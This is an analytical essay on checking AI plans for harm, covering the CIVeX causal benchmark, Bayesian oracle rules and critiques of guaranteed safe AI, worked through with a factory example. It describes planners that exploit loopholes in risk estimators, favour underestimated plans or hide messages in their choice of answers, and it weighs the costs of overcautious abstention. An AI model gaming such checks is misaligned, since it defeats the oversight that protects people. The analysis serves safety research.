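The language models received the same graph and a summary of the same records. When instructed to reason step by step and require a non-negative lower bound, Opus nearly stopped approving harmful actions, while Sonnet still approved some. But under strong confounding, Opus abstained in many cases where CIVeX ran an experiment, and its score was 74 per cent of CIVeX's. The strong-confounding results for the two reasoning versions cover only five of the seven batches of cases because the budget for model calls ran out. The results are also limited to two models and one style of prompt.

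CIVeX's only errors were failures to execute helpful actions. It missed 28 per cent of these actions under strong confounding and 40 per cent under moderate confounding.

Under strong confounding, CIVeX's advantage came entirely from experiments. When Rovai replaced every request for an experiment with an abstention, CIVeX scored 0.99, the same as always abstaining. The experiments were idealised, since the simulator supplied data from a perfect randomised trial without the accidents, delays or expense of a real one. This also explains why CIVeX's results stayed the same however strong the hidden cause was. Under moderate confounding, the graph and the records helped on their own. CIVeX scored 2.04 without experiments, compared with 1.43 for always abstaining and 2.29 for the full method.

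Rovai also used data from an infant health programme, with real descriptions of the children and simulated outcomes. Treatment harmed 487 of the 7,470 cases, and CIVeX approved it for 10 of them. On logs from the online shop ZOZOTOWN, CIVeX made no false executions, but it appears to have approved nothing. A simpler method approved a third of the items, half of them wrongly, and made the right decision on 56.2 per cent overall. Because its right and wrong approvals were equal in number, 56.2 per cent of the items should have been refused. CIVeX's accuracy was also 56.2 per cent, which is what it would score by refusing every item.

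### What the guarantee covers

Rovai proves that the probability that an action is both harmful and executed by CIVeX is at most 5 per cent. The proof assumes that the graph is correct, that one case doesn't affect another, that the records contain enough cases with and without the action under every relevant condition, and that the confidence bound is valid.

This is a limit on the joint probability of approval and harm. The proof doesn't show that at most 5 per cent of approved actions are harmful, although the abstract of *CIVeX* could suggest this by describing the limit as "per execute". Suppose a planner submits 1,000 plans, of which 900 are just above the harm limit and 100 are well below it. The check may pass 5 per cent of the harmful plans, or 45, and all 100 of the others. Only 4.5 per cent of the submitted plans are then both approved and harmful, which is within the theorem's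 limit, but 31 per cent of the approved plans are harmful. That share depends on what the planner submits, and a planner that looks for easy ways to pass may submit mostly harmful plans.

The absence of false executions in 1,890 cases also gives less assurance than it seems to, because the cases came in seven randomly generated batches. If the cases were independent, the true rate would be below about 0.16 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but if errors tend to occur together within a batch, the corresponding limit is 3/7, or 43 per cent. Rovai recommends the 43 per cent figure for generalising from the benchmark.

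### A graph that leaves out the common cause

For causal Goodhart, the most important condition is that the graph is correct. Rovai tested CIVeX on graphs with some of the recorded common causes hidden. CIVeX again made no false executions, but its rate of correct executions fell from 32.4 to 17.9 per cent. However, wherever Rovai hid a variable, the graph marked a hidden common cause. CIVeX could therefore identify where the records were untrustworthy, and it experimented or abstained. Rovai did not test a graph that omits a common cause without marking it, as happens when developers haven't thought of the cause.

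In the plant, this would be a graph with only an arrow from the alarm to harm. The query is then identifiable, and the estimate for silencing every alarm is the observational figure of 4.5 per cent. With one month's records, the upper bound is 5.5 per cent, so the check rejects the plan, but only because there is too little data. With four months of records at the same rates, the bound falls to 4.97 per cent and the check approves the plan. The confidence bound covers only random variation in the records, so collecting more of them brings the bound closer to the wrong estimate.

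The certificate might help here if someone who knows the plant reads it. An engineer could see that the approval depends on quiet alarms and safety having no common cause, and object that maintenance causes both.

### Checking against several graphs

Developers who are unsure of the causal graph can give CIVeX several candidate graphs. It then approves a plan only if the effect is identifiable under every graph and the worst of the confidence bounds meets the limit. If one of the graphs is correct, the 5 per cent guarantee still holds, because a harmful plan must also pass under that graph. Rovai describes this rule but ran the benchmark with one graph at a time.

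When the four months of records include maintenance, two candidate graphs fit them equally well. One has the correct arrow from maintenance to the alarm, and the other has that arrow reversed. The upper bound for the plan to silence every alarm is 11.7 per cent under the first graph and 4.97 per cent under the second. The check uses the higher bound and rejects the plan.

Developers have to decide which causal graphs are plausible enough to include in the check. Adding a graph can never turn a rejection into an approval, but somebody can always propose an unrecorded cause that influences both the action and harm. If the list includes a graph with such a cause for every action, no effect is identifiable from the records, and the check never approves anything without a trial.

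### Weighing theories by their probability

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use probabilities to decide what to do with a plan. Each theory of how the world works starts with a prior probability. As data arrive, the probability rises for theories that predicted them well and falls for the others. Averaging the theories' predictions of harm could let several wrong theories outweigh the right one, so Bengio and colleagues propose two more cautious rules.

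The first method multiplies each theory's current probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product. Given enough independent data from a fixed source, this prediction is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof requires every theory to predict a different distribution of data.

The second rule keeps a set of plausible theories and uses the worst prediction among them. It ranks the theories from most to least probable, and keeps a theory if

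P(theory | data) ≥ α × (total probability of this theory and all those ranked above it)

Let δ be an acceptable chance of failure. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at all times, so the true harm never exceeds the worst prediction. This rule does not require independent data or distinguishable theories, but the true theory must have a prior probability above zero.

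The important case for the plant is when the records can't distinguish between theories. If the log contains only alarms and harm, reviewers might give a 95 per cent probability to the theory that alarms distract operators, and 5 per cent to the theory that maintenance is a hidden common cause. After silencing every alarm, the harm rate would be 4.5 per cent under the first theory and 10.5 per cent under the second. A longer log won't change the probabilities reviewers give to the two theories.

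Averaging the theories gives 4.8 per cent, so the plan passes. The first cautious rule compares 0.95 × 4.5 with 0.05 × 10.5 and chooses the distraction theory. It also passes the plan, because the rule requires distinguishable theories and these aren't. The second rule rejects the plan if α is at most 0.05. With a larger α, it drops the maintenance theory and approves the plan. The verdict depends on the prior and on α, and more records would not change it.

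An experiment changes the probabilities quickly. If reviewers silence 50 sounding alarms at random and observe nine accidents, about as many as the maintenance theory predicts, that theory's probability rises from 5 to about 97 per cent, and all the rules then reject the plan.

Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar ambiguity in the records of harm. The data could show when harm occurred, or only when somebody *recorded* harm. These two theories agree as long as the recording works, so the data can't be used to choose between them. A plan that switched off the plant's accident reports would look perfectly safe under the second theory. With a small enough α, the check keeps both theories and can reject the plan if tampering with the reports is harmful under the first.

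They tested the rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which explodes if a payout is too high. With α close to 0, the second rule rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. With α between these extremes, it performed much like averaging. Even when the check used the true theory, the machine often exploded if the limit was 10 per cent per action, because 25 actions at that risk lead to an explosion 93 per cent of the time. Risk accumulates in the same way under the plant's limit. A machine with a 5 per cent chance of causing harm each month has a 46 per cent chance of causing it within a year.

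### The cost of abstaining

Refusing a plan leaves the present situation in place, which may be dangerous. The plant has 130 cases of harm a month, and maintaining every machine would reduce this to 20. Withholding judgement on that plan for a month while reviewers look for better data may lead to 110 avoidable cases of harm.

One remedy is to compare a plan with doing nothing. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme on verified AI, gives an example of a specification that limits harm relative to doing nothing. Under such a rule, the plant could sound every alarm, which would lower harm from 6.5 to 5.5 per cent but fail the fixed limit. But if doing nothing is already very harmful, the rule also accepts poor plans, such as one with 6.4 per cent harm.

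How much caution is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a mistake. Rovai's scoring deducts 30 per cent of an action's benefit for each missed opportunity. CIVeX still beat always abstaining when Rovai varied this figure between 0 and 100 per cent, but the experiments were idealised in every version. In the plant, a wrong approval injures people, and a wrong refusal may do so too. A high rate of refusal is easier to justify for a plan that could release a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues list limiting overcaution as an unsolved problem, and suggest that a check might learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless actions.

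### Errors that remain when the graph is correct

Even with the right causal graph, harm estimates vary by chance, and a planner that compares many plans will tend to pick ones whose harm is underestimated. If 20 plans are each just above the harm limit and their estimation errors are independent, at least one will pass a 95 per cent test 64 per cent of the time. Reviewers can use a stricter bound when a planner submits many plans, or estimate the chosen plan's harm again from fresh data.

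The plan may also use values that nobody has tried. Suppose faster machines cause more harm, and the log shows 1 per cent harm at 80 parts an hour and 2 per cent at 100. A straight line through these points predicts 4 per cent at 140, but if bearings overheat above 120, the true figure could be 15 per cent. The graph correctly shows that speed affects harm, but the records don't show how harm changes at high speeds. CIVeX's benchmark version fits straight lines to the data, so its confidence bound would not account for the overheating. A check should withhold judgement beyond the recorded speeds or require a trial at the new speed.

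A plan can also change a mechanism that the model treats as fixed, such as by overwhelming the plant's technicians with too many alarms. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles safely. Once other drivers are used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the earlier safety estimate might no longer hold.

One recommendation is to monitor the system during use and switch to a backup if observations contradict the world model. In the plant, reviewers relying on a mistaken model that predicted 4.5 per cent harm after silencing the alarms would expect about 9 accidents in the first three days. They would see about 21 and could turn the alarms back on. Monitoring limits the damage from frequent, visible harms, but it can't prevent the first accident, so it offers little protection against a single catastrophe.

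A causal graph can be correct for every action its developers considered and still leave out a variable that some other action changes. Suppose 1,000 plans pass the check and ten of them are dangerous because of this omission. Reviewers who tested plans at random would find that about 1 per cent were dangerous. But if those ten also score best on the planner's objective, the planner will pick one of them every time. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

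The paper *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes limiting what the planner can choose. If a verifier also required proof that a solution is the only correct one, an AI system could only give that solution or decline. This would prevent it from hiding messages or side effects in its choice between acceptable answers. The restriction would not solve the plant's problem, because the cheapest plan that passes a faulty check can be unique and still dangerous.

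### Whether anyone can build an adequate world model

All these checks need someone to supply a good causal model, or at least a list that includes one. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that guaranteed safe AI only moves the problem, because its proponents must then show that the world model matches the real world. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of formal rules. He doubts that, even with such rules, anyone could collect accurate enough data on starting conditions to derive strong guarantees.

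One reader replied in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that scientists do know the fundamental laws governing everyday matter, and that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. The second point is more useful for the plant. Physics is little help in predicting whether a technician will answer an alarm, but an engineer could fit alarms that no software can silence, so the checking model would not need to predict what silencing them does.

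Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is weaker where knowledge is poor. Second, the most worrying scenarios assume an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, and such a system would need an accurate model of the world. They argue that if such a system is possible, so is an adequate model. Third, every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and using a world model at least makes them explicit.

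The second reply is the weakest. A planner needs to predict only whether its own plan will reach its goal, but a checker must predict every harmful side effect of every plan it approves. An AI system could therefore be dangerous without having a model good enough for checking. It might also have a good model in a form that people can't extract or audit. The third reply is correct, but it has a limit. In the plant example with the omitted arrow, an explicit graph lets an engineer notice that maintenance is missing, but it won't include a cause that nobody has thought of.

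The most detailed proposal in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* follows from the first reply. A model can be reliable without being precise if the range of outcomes it allows always contains the true one. Formal methods researchers call such a model a *sound overapproximation*. For example, engineers may be able to show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model allow a set of possible behaviours and that the verifier check the plan against each one.

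The post applies the idea to viruses. It argues that one could guarantee that a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and ruling out any combination that lets the virus enter, without simulating a human body. This check would also exclude some useful gene therapies. The guarantee depends on the causal claim that infection always requires such an interaction. Biologists can examine that claim much more easily than a simulation of the whole body.

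A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that such approximations can be both sound and informative, and adds that runtime monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. Another critic asks how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The objection about monitoring seems mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the world model being correct, and monitoring tests whether it is. The objection about informativeness is more serious. In the plant, the range of 2.45 to 47.45 per cent for silencing every alarm is sound but too wide to justify approval, and narrowing it with a wrong assumption could make it unsound.

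In their post, the defenders limit their claim to fields that scientists understand well and where chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. They say the approach is a poor fit for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular people do. They also expect AI tools to help experts write models much faster, but want people to be able to audit the result.

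Funding has moved towards the easier cases. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by ARIA, the British research agency that funds the programme, Dalrymple names a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a demonstration. Ammann confirms that the initial focus is cybersecurity, and reports that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified gatekeepers has become less likely. Software is easier to model than many physical systems because people design most of its mechanisms and can inspect the code. A plant with technicians, neglected machines and an incomplete log is much harder, and a successful firewall would be only weak evidence that such a plant can be modelled.
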